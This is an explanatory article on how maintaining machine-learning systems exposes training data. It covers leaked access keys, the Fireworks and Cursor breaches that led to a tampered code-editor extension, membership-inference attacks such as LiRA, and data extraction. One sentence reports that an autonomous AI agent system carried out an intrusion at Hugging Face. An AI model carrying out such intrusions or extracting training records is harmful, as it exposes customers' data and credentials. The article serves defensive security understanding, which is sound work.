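# How maintaining machine-learning systems exposes training data, and how exposed data puts the system at risk

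## What maintenance is and where it meets the training data

A machine-learning system is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The training dataset holds these examples as records, with their labels (the right answers) and any data the owner keeps for retraining the model later. Maintenance is all work on the model after its first release, including monitoring, debugging, relabelling, retraining, deleting records and replacing versions. Most of this work needs the training dataset in some form, so the people, suppliers and tools that maintain the model also get access to these records, which may be medical files, private messages or bank payments. That access can expose the data, and someone who has seen the data or has access to the next round of training may be able to make the system misbehave.

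A model is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs the function on examples with known answers, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), a technical report (TR 104 221) from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, describes repeating this loop until the accuracy is acceptable. The parameters then stay fixed, and the model can make predictions without the dataset. If nothing ever changed, the owner could lock the dataset away permanently.

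The running example is an imaginary bank whose fraud-detection model was trained on 1,000,000 card transactions. Each record holds an amount, a time, a merchant, a customer and a label, "fraud" or "genuine". The bank receives 20,000 new transactions every month, 2% of the original number.

### Why the model does not stay finished

When criminals change their methods, the features that indicate a fraudulent payment change too. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) defines this concept drift as a change over time in P(y | x), the probability of a label y given the features x of a case. The change can happen overnight, build up over weeks, or recur with the seasons. A change in x alone is not concept drift and may do no harm. In a public fraud dataset of 590,000 transactions, Dasari found that 190 of 428 features had shifted between the earlier and later halves, yet the model's performance did not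 reliably get worse. On the same data, an automatic drift detector used all its allowed retraining runs on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations.

Many firms retrain on a fixed schedule. In Dasari's simulations of models that stay frozen between retraining runs, this beat retraining triggered by alarms under both abrupt and gradual drift, and did worse only when old conditions kept returning. When the model learned from each labelled case immediately, the choice hardly mattered, but that result assumes immediate labels, which a bank does not have. A fixed schedule also creates a security risk that accuracy figures do not show, because people who retrain every month need access every month, and it is tempting to leave that access switched on.

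Labels can also be wrong. According to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022), investigators have time to check only some of the alerts, and fraud that raised no alert is discovered only if the customer reports it. Some customers rarely read their statements, so fraud can go unreported. Labels also arrive late. In the card-fraud system that *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured, only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day; most took up to a week or ten days. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that the true answer arrives 30 to 180 days after the decision. Both figures can be right because a bank can block a card long before anyone determines which payments on it were fraudulent. In either case, staff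 have to keep returning to the dataset to correct old records.

Two further reasons have little to do with fraud. A customer may ask the bank to erase personal data, a right that European data-protection law grants under certain conditions. Deleting the customer's record doesn't change the model's parameters, so the bank may also have to retrain the model without it or try unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never used the record. The system may also have a fault, such as a script that has misread foreign currencies for three weeks, and an engineer will usually have to look at real records to find it.

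### One month at the bank

*AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, defines model maintenance as monitoring the model's inputs and results, detecting drift, and retraining when needed. In practice, maintenance involves more steps. The access each step needs varies much less between firms than job titles do.

Maintenance begins with monitoring, for which operations staff and their software need to read incoming transactions, the model's scores and the logs, but not change them. One method that ENISA describes compares the statistics of current inputs with those of the training dataset, so the monitoring tool must also read that dataset, or at least a summary of it. Because true labels arrive late, *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), by Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express, proposes a way to detect drift before they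 arrive. Another common technique for monitoring without labels estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that under drift the estimate is typically too high. Sooner or later someone opens individual cases. Retraining is only one possible response, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) also considers alerting a person and returning to an earlier version. An alert leads a person to examine the data, and a rollback works only if the bank has kept its old models.

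Data engineers collect the month's 20,000 transactions by extracting records from the payment systems, then cleaning, joining and storing them. They can both read and change the data, and they probably have the broadest access of anyone in the cycle. Outside suppliers also contribute data. For example, a company that sells merchant risk ratings writes a field into the bank's records, perhaps without being able to read the rest. Anyone with a card also contributes in a limited sense, because each payment becomes a row, so a fraudster can add rows without logging in to the bank's systems.

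Fraud investigators do the labelling. In the industrial system behind *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), investigators received 100 alerts a day, and their findings became new training labels. At that rate, the imaginary bank's staff would check about 3,000 of the month's 20,000 transactions, and the rest would be treated as genuine unless a customer complained. *ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one cheque-fraud alert at the Royal Bank of Canada can take up to twenty minutes to investigate and involve several old systems. A hundred such alerts could take 33 hours of work a day, so a whole team needs to be able to read customers' histories and change labels. *FAA Framework* (2025) uses large language models to automate most of a card-fraud investigation. Such a tool has to read what an investigator reads, and it can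 also change labels if the bank lets it record verdicts.

Then a data scientist starts the training run. The run may train a model from scratch on all 1,020,000 records, or it may fine-tune the existing model, which means training it further on a smaller and usually more specific set, such as the 20,000 new records. ENISA describes a popular compromise that uses only a recent window of data. With a 12-month window, the imaginary bank would train on 240,000 records and leave more than three-quarters of the original million unused but still stored. The data scientist and the training software must read the data. Neither has to change it, although the person who debugs a model is often the one who repairs a bad row. If the bank rents a cloud service for training, the supplier's systems also handle the records.

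The run produces an update, which is a change to the parameters caused by training on added, changed or removed data. Each version of the model between two updates is a snapshot. Dasari stresses that the old model keeps serving while the new one trains and waits for deployment, so snapshots overlap in time.

Testers compare the candidate with the current model on records that were left out of training. They read the inputs and labels but should not be able to change them, because anyone who can edit the test labels can make a bad model pass. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, standard practice at large payment processors is to run a candidate in parallel with the live model before promoting it, and observation windows of 120 days or more are common for fraud models. A bank that retrained monthly and waited 120 days would have about four candidates under observation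 at a time.

Release requires the least direct handling of data. The engineer who installs the new version handles a file of parameters and no transactions, but because the parameters were learned from the training records, they can reveal something about those records.

The archive of old snapshots, datasets and logs comes last. Storage administrators can usually read and delete all of it, and some can overwrite it. There are good reasons to keep the archive. The European standard EN 304 223 (ETSI, 2025) advises operators to make sure they can restore a known good state, and *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, recommends an append-only ledger of changes to the data. The guidance also notes that owners may need to delete older material. These aims conflict when a customer asks for erasure, because each backup is another copy to find.

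EN 304 223 allows non-public training data only in the training and development environments. The bank can follow this rule for the dataset itself, but much of the content is also held outside those environments, because the bank's investigators work on the same transactions in their case files and monitoring tools keep many of them in logs.

### Confidentiality, integrity and four attacker positions

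Confidentiality means only authorised people can learn the information. Integrity means the data, the model and its outputs have not been altered without authorisation and behave as intended. Security people usually add availability, which means authorised users can use the system when they need it. Researchers who study attacks often write "privacy" where a security engineer would expect "confidentiality", as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

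Both definitions depend on who counts as authorised, which maintenance makes hard to decide. For example, an investigator might use a valid login to look up a neighbour's payments without a legitimate reason. ENISA lists company insiders, including contractors, as a threat, and counts those who corrupt a dataset by accident.

What an attacker can do depends on which of four kinds of access they have. An attacker who can read stored data, for example through a contractor's database account or a stolen backup, can do harm without the model. One who can only query the model submits transactions and sees the results. A shopper sees only whether a payment goes through, while a tester sees an exact score, which is far more informative. An attacker who holds the model's parameters, perhaps as an employee of the hosting company, can inspect the model's internal workings and run a private copy as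 often as they like without appearing in the bank's logs. An attacker who can write to the data can try poisoning, which means adding or changing training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants.

NIST classifies attackers' access somewhat differently. It lists six attacker capabilities for predictive models, including control of training data, control of the model and query access. Control of the model means being able to alter its parameters, not just having a copy. NIST also considers whether the attacker can choose the labels. A corrupt investigator can, while a fraudster with a card can only create rows for the bank to label. NIST treats reading the training data as part of the attacker's knowledge rather than as one of the six capabilities. That knowledge ranges from "white-box" (full knowledge of the system, including the training data) to "black-box" (little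 or none), and NIST notes that access without any power to modify can still be crucial for stronger attacks. In a study of maintenance, reading deserves its own position because it is the access that maintenance work grants most freely. One person can also hold more than one position. The bank's data engineers can read and write the data from the first day, and a data scientist who trains the model reads the records and holds the parameters.

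### Where ETSI places the risks

ETSI's TR 104 221, published in January 2025, assigns security problems to each phase of the machine-learning life cycle.

| Life-cycle phase | Problems specific to machine learning |
|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Integrity |
| Data curation | Integrity |
| Model design | None (generic issues only) |
| Software build | None (generic issues only) |
| Training | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
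| Testing | Availability |
| Deployment | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
| Upgrades | Integrity, availability |

The table lists confidentiality problems for training and deployment but not for upgrades. Consistent with this, the text on upgrades recommends managing parameter updates carefully because a compromise can cause integrity or availability problems. It lists two such problems, a backdoor (behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger) and poisoning of the updated parameters.

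Some of the blanks are there because ETSI counts only problems peculiar to machine learning. If a thief copies the bank's transaction table during data collection, that falls under ordinary computer security. ENISA lists the disclosure of personal information "at all stages" of the life cycle, but its list also includes ordinary breaches, so the two documents do not directly contradict each other.

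Another possible defense of the upgrades row is that a monthly retraining run repeats training and deployment, so the confidentiality entries for those phases already cover it. The NSA guidance comes close to this view when it recommends that new data and user feedback meet the same security standards as the original training data. EN 304 223 partly supports it too, by advising developers to treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. However, its list of definitions doesn't include "major", and a bank might reasonably doubt that adding 2% more data counts as a major update.

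The defence works only if an update reveals nothing beyond what each snapshot reveals separately, which is far from obvious. The difference between the bank's June and July models comes largely from 20,000 transactions known to be recent, and a person who can query or hold both versions can study that difference, which neither version shows alone. ETSI's table does not account for this possibility, and the research on updates discussed later tests the table's classification.

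## How maintenance access exposes stored training data

Stored training data often leaks through copies or access that maintainers set up for good reasons. For example, an engineer copies records to find a fault, or a company gives a supplier a key to the data so that the supplier can train a model. The access usually covers more data than the job requires, and an attacker who takes it over gets everything it covers.

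At the imaginary bank, for example, the script misread foreign currencies for three weeks, during which about 14,000 transactions arrived. If one in twenty was foreign, the engineer needs 700 rows, and probably only the amount, currency and time from each. But the quickest way to start is to copy the whole table to a test machine, which puts 1,020,000 records there, each linked to a customer. The engineer needs only 0.07% of those records.

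### Debugging copies, notebooks and experiment records

A debugging copy is dangerous mainly because it remains after the fault is fixed. Once the script is repaired, the engineer has no particular reason to think about the copy again. The bank protects its main table with logins, alerts and access reviews, but the copy has only the test machine's protections. Staff who handle a later erasure request may not know that the copy exists. The rule in EN 304 223 that keeps non-public training data inside training and development environments wouldn't necessarily help, because a test machine used for debugging can reasonably count as a development environment.

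Notebooks produce smaller copies, which people often make without noticing. A notebook is a document in which a data scientist writes code and sees each result directly below it, and the file stores both. If someone prints twenty customers' transactions to check a column, the file keeps them. If a colleague then asks how the check works, they will probably send the notebook, which contains the transactions as well as the code the colleague needed. Clearing the results afterwards does little to remove the data if the team keeps its notebooks in a version-control system, which retains earlier versions of every file.

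A team that retrains every month keeps a record of each training run, including its settings, its scores and often some of the cases the model got wrong. Testers need those cases because they can't tell from an average score what kind of payment the model misses. But the cases are real transactions, and many are frauds against identifiable people.

The software that stores these records often belongs to an outside company. It may also hold customers' access keys, which it needs to call the models it tests. In May 2026, Braintrust, which sells a platform for evaluating and monitoring AI systems, discovered that hackers had entered one of its cloud accounts. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, the hackers reached keys for AI providers that customers had stored there, and Braintrust urged customers to replace them. The breach therefore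 put customers' accounts with those providers at risk.

### Backups and the Microsoft storage link

Backups deliberately include more than an administrator needs to restore one damaged table, because the administrator can't know in advance which file someone will lose. A thief who takes the backup gets everything that was on the machine, including material that nobody would have put into a training dataset.

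Microsoft's AI research staff exposed 38 terabytes of private data through a link meant for downloading image-recognition models. The security company Wiz found the link in June 2023 on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The link contained a shared access signature, a token that gives anyone with the link whatever permissions its creator chose. Visitors only needed to read some model files, but this token gave access to the entire cloud storage account, which also held backups of two employees' workstations. The backups contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages.

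The link also let anyone who followed it delete or replace files, including the models that the public was downloading, because its creator had selected full control instead of read-only permission. Wiz pointed out that these models used a file format that can run code when a program loads it. An attacker could therefore have replaced a model to attack the people who loaded it. Neither company reported that this had happened, and Microsoft said that the link had exposed no customer data.

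The token had also been public for a long time. Microsoft's staff first published one in July 2020, and in October 2021 they extended the expiry date to 2051. Microsoft cancelled the token two days after Wiz reported the problem.

### Access keys that outlast the job

An access key is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a login. Maintenance depends on these keys because a retraining run may start at three in the morning, when nobody is there to type a password. If the bank's monthly run takes six hours, the program needs its key for less than 1% of the month. A key with no expiry date works for the rest of the month too, and may still work after the bank changes suppliers.

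Owners often leave leaked keys active. The security newsletter tl;dr sec relays research on 64,024 leaked keys for Amazon's cloud service, of which 88% still worked. Their median age was five years. About 84% gave full administrator access, and one in six was a root key, which controls the whole account. Leaked keys probably belong to owners who are less careful than average, so these figures shouldn't be applied to keys in general. But they suggest that if a thief finds an old key in an old file, there is a good chance that it still works.

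Thieves can also use stolen keys well before a periodic review would catch them. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that disclosed security incidents between October and early November 2026. Wiz followed two companies whose keys attackers had obtained through one of these platforms. In both cases, someone tested the keys within 30 minutes. One key then received 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently to check that it still worked, before receiving about 800,000 calls over 30 hours. The other key, which had restrictions, reappeared a week later, when a single address made about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. More than a million succeeded despite the restrictions.

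The thieves in these two cases wanted to run AI models at someone else's expense, a practice called LLMjacking, and the bill came to more than $100,000 at list prices. They were not looking for training data. But attackers who collect keys in bulk will also collect some that give access to datasets, and they can easily find out what each key does.

Some storage services do not let the owner restrict a key. Scott Piper of Wiz compared six smaller cloud companies' storage services, all modelled on Amazon's. According to tl;dr sec's summary, only Cloudflare, DigitalOcean and Nebius let a customer limit a key to reading or to one bucket (a named container for stored files), and only DigitalOcean and Nebius offered logs of access to the data itself. A bank that stored its transactions with one of the other three companies would have to give a training supplier more access than the supplier needed,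 and after a theft the bank might be unable to tell which files had been copied.

### Labelling contractors and the Mercor breach

A person who labels data needs only one case at a time, with enough background to judge it, but the company that employs the labellers holds much more. If the imaginary bank sent its 3,000 checked transactions a month to a contractor, the contractor would have 36,000 after a year unless it deleted them. It would also have personal files on the labellers and the bank's instructions to them, which describe in plain language what the bank considers suspicious.

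Mercor, a large supplier of this kind, recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to write and grade training data for AI developers. At the end of March 2026, the company confirmed a security incident connected to LiteLLM, an open-source program that passes requests between applications and AI models. Mercor told the news site TechCrunch that it was one of thousands of companies affected.

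According to Autodesk, a software company named in the data stolen in the LiteLLM attack, the attackers first exploited a weakness in the automated build process of a widely used security scanner. LiteLLM's developers used that scanner, and through it the attackers obtained the tokens for publishing LiteLLM. They then released malicious versions, which companies installed as ordinary updates.

Much of what circulated about Mercor's losses came from the hackers. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes, including source code, a database and recorded interviews. Extortion groups have a reason to exaggerate, since they want the victim to pay. Mercor confirmed the incident but not that amount, and it declined to say whether anyone had taken customer or contractor data. *Wired* reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. Meta evidently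 took the possibility of a leak seriously, but the pause does not verify the hackers' claim.

A company's name in genuine stolen data is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that anyone broke into the company's systems. The archive from the LiteLLM attack, which researchers drew attention to in August 2026, contained development secrets and login credentials from several organisations. Autodesk investigated because the archive referred to it, and found no indication that the attack had affected its systems or data.

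### Logs that become training data

Programs write logs so that engineers can find out later what went wrong. Usually nobody checks each line for secrets, because only a few colleagues are expected to read the logs. When the owner decides to train a model on them, many more people read them, including suppliers, and the owner has a reason to keep the logs for years.

Coding agents, which are AI systems that read and edit files and run commands for a programmer, produce especially detailed logs. These logs, called traces, record the requests, the steps and the results. A developer who wants to train a better agent needs to know which steps the agent took and whether they worked. The trace may also contain a password that the agent read in a settings file or that the user pasted into the conversation, though a placeholder would usually work just as well for training.

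Unlike the other excess data in this section, a stolen credential gives the thief access to another system, which may contain more credentials. A stolen payment record, for example, harms the customer it describes but doesn't provide that access.

### From a read-only bucket to tampered software

In the autumn of 2026, an attacker used stored traces to reach the software on programmers' computers. The traces belonged to Cursor, a company owned by SpaceX that makes an AI-assisted code editor. Fireworks AI supplied Cursor with services for training and for inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs (Le Monde Informatique, *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque*, 2026).

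Cursor put traces into a storage bucket for model training and gave Fireworks a read-only key to it, which is all the access a training supplier needs. The traces came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that excludes a user's data from training. Most of the traces dated from 2025.

An attacker obtained the key, which Cursor says Fireworks had exposed, and copied data from the bucket. Some traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. According to *커서, 클로드 코드 악성 확장의 출발점으로 파이어웍스 지목…노출된 키로 작업 기록 복사했다* (송, 2026), which summarises the report that Cursor published on 13 November, a small number of these credentials gave the attacker access to online business tools that Cursor used. These tools held archived source code, support records, email conversations, usage figures and summaries of conversations with coding agents. The attacker also found credentials that customers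 had sent to Cursor's support staff.

On 29 October the attacker used another credential from Cursor's internal data to reach the cache behind the company's extension marketplace. Extensions add functions to a code editor, and the cache holds the copies that users download. The attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension there, which did not require breaking into Anthropic. The copies carried the genuine extension's identifier (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*), so users had little reason to suspect them.

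According to Cursor's report, the attacker changed the extension only in Cursor's own cache, and the altered version was never distributed by Open VSX, the public catalogue from which Cursor's marketplace takes extensions. Earlier reports, including Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), had located it on Open VSX. The location matters because other code editors also rely on Open VSX.

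The altered copies were available for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reported these times on 30 October, along with Cursor's estimate that at most 5,000 users were affected. That estimate is an upper limit on how many people downloaded an altered copy, and Le Monde Informatique rightly warns against reading it as a count of infected machines.

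Once loaded, the extension tried to set up a lasting remote login through SSH, a standard tool for controlling another computer. News reports call this a backdoor, meaning a way into a computer rather than a backdoor in a model. Cursor said that errors in the malicious code and missing administrator rights prevented remote login on most Windows and Mac machines. The extension could still send information to the attacker. Help Net Security reported that this included the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like credentials. The attacker could have used such a list to choose which machines to target first.

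### How many people it affected, and what it says about integrity

Cursor says the attacker accessed the traces of fewer than 0.05% of users outside Privacy Mode, and that fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials (keys that let one program use another) exposed. Le Monde Informatique gives the first figure as a share of all users, but 송 and Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026) both limit it to those outside Privacy Mode. Neither figure includes people who only downloaded the altered extension.

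These small shares are a poor measure of the danger because the attacker needed only a few working credentials. If 0.01% of the imaginary bank's records contained a credential, someone who copied the dataset would have about 100 to try. A cleaning process that removed 99% of them would still leave one, which might be enough.

Containing the attack took far more work than removing the credentials before sharing the traces would have. Cursor detected unauthorised activity through its monitoring and blocked the last of it on 1 November. It cancelled the Fireworks key, ended Fireworks' access to all shared datasets and moved its inference work to other suppliers. It also rebuilt the marketplace and replaced credentials throughout its internal systems, including many it had no evidence the attacker had seen. According to 송, Cursor shut down more services than the evidence required, and some product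 features temporarily stopped working.

The case shows that read-only access to training data can lead to an integrity failure. The restriction on the key worked, and there is no report that the attacker changed anything in the bucket. But the bucket contained credentials that worked on Cursor's other systems, and the attacker used them to gain further access, eventually including write access to the marketplace cache. A company that treats its training data as only a confidentiality risk, because suppliers can't alter it, would have missed this risk.

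The attacker altered software, but nobody reported poisoned training data or tampering with a model. Cursor says that its production systems, its customers' code repositories and the keys it uses to sign official releases were unaffected. The read-only restriction may have helped prevent poisoning, since an attacker who could write to the bucket might have altered the traces. The case is therefore good evidence about credentials in training data, but it doesn't show how easily a leak leads to a corrupted model.

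The account of the earlier steps, from the bucket to the cache, rests mainly on Cursor's own investigation, and Cursor had an interest in tracing the problem to its supplier. Cursor wrote that "It started at Fireworks", but also acknowledged that the incident involved data it had stored and shared, credentials it had issued and systems it ran. Outside researchers examined the altered extension, and Microsoft confirmed that its own marketplace had not distributed it.

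Attackers who gain access to both datasets and credentials do not always alter anything. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts public models and datasets, found that an intruder had accessed some of its internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. An autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but the company was still determining whether the intruder had accessed partners' or customers' data.

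### Which Fireworks incident exposed the key

Fireworks had two security incidents in October, and the key could have leaked in either. In *Fireworks AI Breach*, David (2026) collected the dates from the companies' notices. The table combines these dates with later statements from Cursor and Notion, which makes workplace software and also used Fireworks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds someone misusing its internal credentials |
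| 7 October | An attacker uses compromised credentials to access Uber's data |
| 9 October | Uber learns of the breach and cuts its data connections |
| 23 October | A cloud company that hosts Fireworks' research machines has a security incident |
| 24 October | The attacker uses that incident to reach Fireworks' development machines |
| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace serves the altered extension |
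| 1 November | Cursor blocks the attacker's last known activity |
| 2 November | Fireworks notifies Notion |
| 9 November | Fireworks reports that attackers also reached datasets |
| 13 November | Cursor publishes its account of the intrusion |

In the first incident, the attacker read environment variables (settings a program loads when it starts) from evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. The variables included keys and tokens that customers had stored with Fireworks, and could well have included a key issued by Cursor.

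In the second breach, the attacker ran an unauthorised program on development machines, exposing more customer data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* cites a Bloomberg report that the attacker gained access to tens of thousands of files and that Fireworks was working with Notion and Cursor to limit the consequences. That suggests 24 October, five days before the altered extension appeared.

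The public record does not show which incident exposed the key. The type of material stolen fits the first incident, but the timing and the mention of Cursor fit the second. Cursor's attacker acted after both. David adds that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the losses at Uber, Cursor and Notion.

Uber's case is clearer because an attacker accessed its data sixteen days before 23 October, when the Russian business magazine Инк says the affair began. Uber's loss must therefore date from the first incident or something earlier. Fireworks has not said how anyone obtained its internal credentials.

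### What Notion and Uber lost

Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, inside its product. Fireworks also classified conversations with Notion's AI to support Insights, a feature that shows customers how their staff use the AI. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes Notion's description of both uses. Neither was training, but the second required Fireworks to have the text of real conversations.

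The attackers obtained chat transcripts connected with Insights from less than 1% of Notion's workspaces. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*, most of the exposed records had no direct link to an account and didn't include the author's name or the workspace's identifier. However, the requests still contained everything people had typed, which could include passwords and working keys. Removing identifying fields doesn't remove sensitive information that people type into a free-text box. As with Cursor's traces, any credentials in the text were useless for the job Notion had supplied it for.

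Notion also had to act on uncertain information. The first notice, on 2 November, suggested that the incident involved only synthetic test data. Notion still disconnected from Fireworks and deleted its files there the next morning. Disconnecting meant withdrawing Insights and the models Notion had run through Fireworks. On 6 November, Fireworks warned of possible access to real customer records, and the list of exposed data was final two days later.

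Uber lost more sensitive records. It had built a cloud environment for Fireworks, and the attacker entered with the supplier's valid credentials. David reports that Uber's alerts never went off. A thief using a supplier's login can look much like the supplier at work, and staff would soon ignore an alert that went off whenever the supplier read data.

The first published counts covered only a few states. Whittaker's *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach* lists 2,567 people in Massachusetts, 3,430 in South Carolina and 1,873 in Rhode Island, a total of 7,870. Инк later reported that the attacker had taken the names, addresses, dates of birth and driving-licence numbers of nearly 150,000 drivers. Uber's public statements do not make clear whether it had stored these records there for training or for other work, so they are an example of storage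 shared with an AI supplier, but not necessarily of leaked training data.

Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials on 6 October, and the attacker accessed Uber's data the next day. Fireworks did not notify Uber until 9 October, so Uber could not respond for the first two days. Once notified, Uber cut its data connections. An owner who depends on a supplier to report a theft has to wait for the supplier to notice it, understand it and decide whom to tell.

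The supplier's first report may also be wrong. Fireworks initially said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes the correction, in which Fireworks acknowledged that the attackers had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete models for a limited set of accounts. Fireworks issued the correction on 9 November, 34 days after it discovered the first incident and 11 days after the altered extension appeared in Cursor's marketplace.

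## What a trained model reveals about its data

Every theft described so far involved stored data. A bank that prevented all of them would still have to deploy its model, whose parameters come from the same records. Someone who can query the model may learn about those records without seeing the dataset. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists six attacks that gather information about training data. They include membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data, and data extraction, which means recovering training records, or parts of them, from a model.

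### Why a model memorises some records

Training can reduce a model's error on a record by fitting a pattern that many records share, or by fitting details that belong to that record alone. At the imaginary bank, thousands of small supermarket payments look alike, so the model would get any one of them right even if it hadn't trained on that one. But it will probably label a genuine payment for a piano at three in the morning as fraud unless it trained on that record. Researchers call this dependence on a single record memorisation.

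Good models also memorise some of their training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) cites research suggesting that some memorisation may be necessary for the best accuracy on new cases. The bank can reduce memorisation, but may not be able to remove it without making the model less accurate.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

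Membership inference starts with a complete candidate record, including its label. The simplest attack computes the model's loss on the record, which is the measure of error that training reduces, and classifies the record as training data if the loss is low. Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image classifier they had trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should have been most accurate, it was right only 48% of the time, because some pictures are so easy that any competent model has a low loss on them.

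Their own attack, LiRA, corrects for how easy each record is. The attacker trains many "shadow models" on data like the owner's, some with the candidate record and some without it, and notes the score that each one gives the record. The attacker then compares how well the two groups explain the score from the real model:

Λ = p(score | trained with the record) / p(score | trained without it)

This is a likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other test of the same score finds more members at a given rate of false alarms. In practice the attacker can only estimate the ratio. LiRA assumes that the scores in each group follow a bell curve, so the attacker needs to estimate only two averages and two spreads.

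For the piano payment, suppose that shadow models trained without the record typically give "genuine" a probability of 27%, and those trained with it 73%. LiRA converts a probability p into log(p/(1−p)), which makes the averages about −1 and 1. If the standard deviation is 1 in both groups and the bank's model gives 73%, the ratio is e², so that score is about 7.4 times as likely if the bank trained on the record. For a supermarket payment, both groups would give nearly the same score, the ratio would be close to 1, and the attacker would learn almost nothing.

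Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that an attacker who sees exact scores does nearly as well as one who holds the parameters. The bank's testers are therefore much better placed to run this attack than a shopper is.

The attacker already has the record, so correctly inferring that it was in the training data does harm mainly when membership is itself sensitive. Learning that a payment was among a million card transactions used to train a bank's model adds little to knowing that the customer banks there. The harm would be greater if the bank had trained a model only on customers under investigation, or if a hospital had trained one on patients with a particular disease.

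### Rare members and false hits

Average accuracy is a bad measure of this danger. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time about each user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack finds) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags), such as 0.1%.

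Even a 0.1% false-positive rate can produce many mistakes when members are rare. Suppose an attacker has 101,000 candidate payments, of which the bank trained on 1,000. An attack that finds 10% of members produces 100 true hits. It also flags 0.1% of the other 100,000 payments, which is 100 false hits, so half of its accusations are wrong. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the same attack would have produced 100 true hits and one false one. In general, if π is the share of candidates that are members, the share of hits that are correct is

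π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The piano payment's likelihood ratio of 7.4 would raise its chance of being a member from 1% to only about 7%.

Jebreel and colleagues re-ran LiRA, with 256 shadow models per setup, against models trained as a careful company might train them. They used standard techniques against overfitting, which is when a model fits its training examples much better than new ones. Another setup added transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on a large public dataset. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results and applies them to the 101,000 candidates.

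| Training setup | Accuracy on new pictures | Members found at 0.1% false positives | True hits | False hits | Hits that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LiRA setup | 93.6% | 10.3% | 103 | 100 | 51% |
| With techniques against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 27 | 100 | 21% |
| With transfer learning as well | 97.0% | 0.5% | 5 | 100 | 5% |

In this case, accuracy improved as leakage fell. The original model's accuracy gave little sign of the problem. The model scored 99.9% on its training pictures and 93.6% on new ones, a gap that looks tolerable, but its average loss was 71 times higher on the new ones. The techniques against overfitting cut that ratio to 1.9.

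On the dataset most like the bank's, which contained 197,324 purchase records, the share of members found at the same false-positive rate fell from 4.5% to 0.8%. Carlini and colleagues consider that dataset too simple to represent realistic risks, so the lower share is weak evidence that the bank's records are safe.

An outside attacker also has trouble setting the threshold, because the shadow models only approximate the real one. When Jebreel and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% on the CIFAR-10 models protected against overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033%. Repeated runs also flagged quite different sets of records at such low rates. A single hit is therefore weak evidence about one person, though an attacker may still use it to decide whom to investigate further.

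### Measuring data extraction

An attacker can attempt data extraction without already having the whole record. The attack mainly concerns models that generate text or images. The bank's fraud model returns a score, so it can't output a transaction. But if the bank also fine-tunes a language model on its investigators' case notes to draft new ones, that model could reproduce part of a customer's file.

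The usual test takes a passage of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training data, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50, about 38 words. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), summarising the results of such tests, reports that extraction increases with model size and with how often the text occurs in the training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

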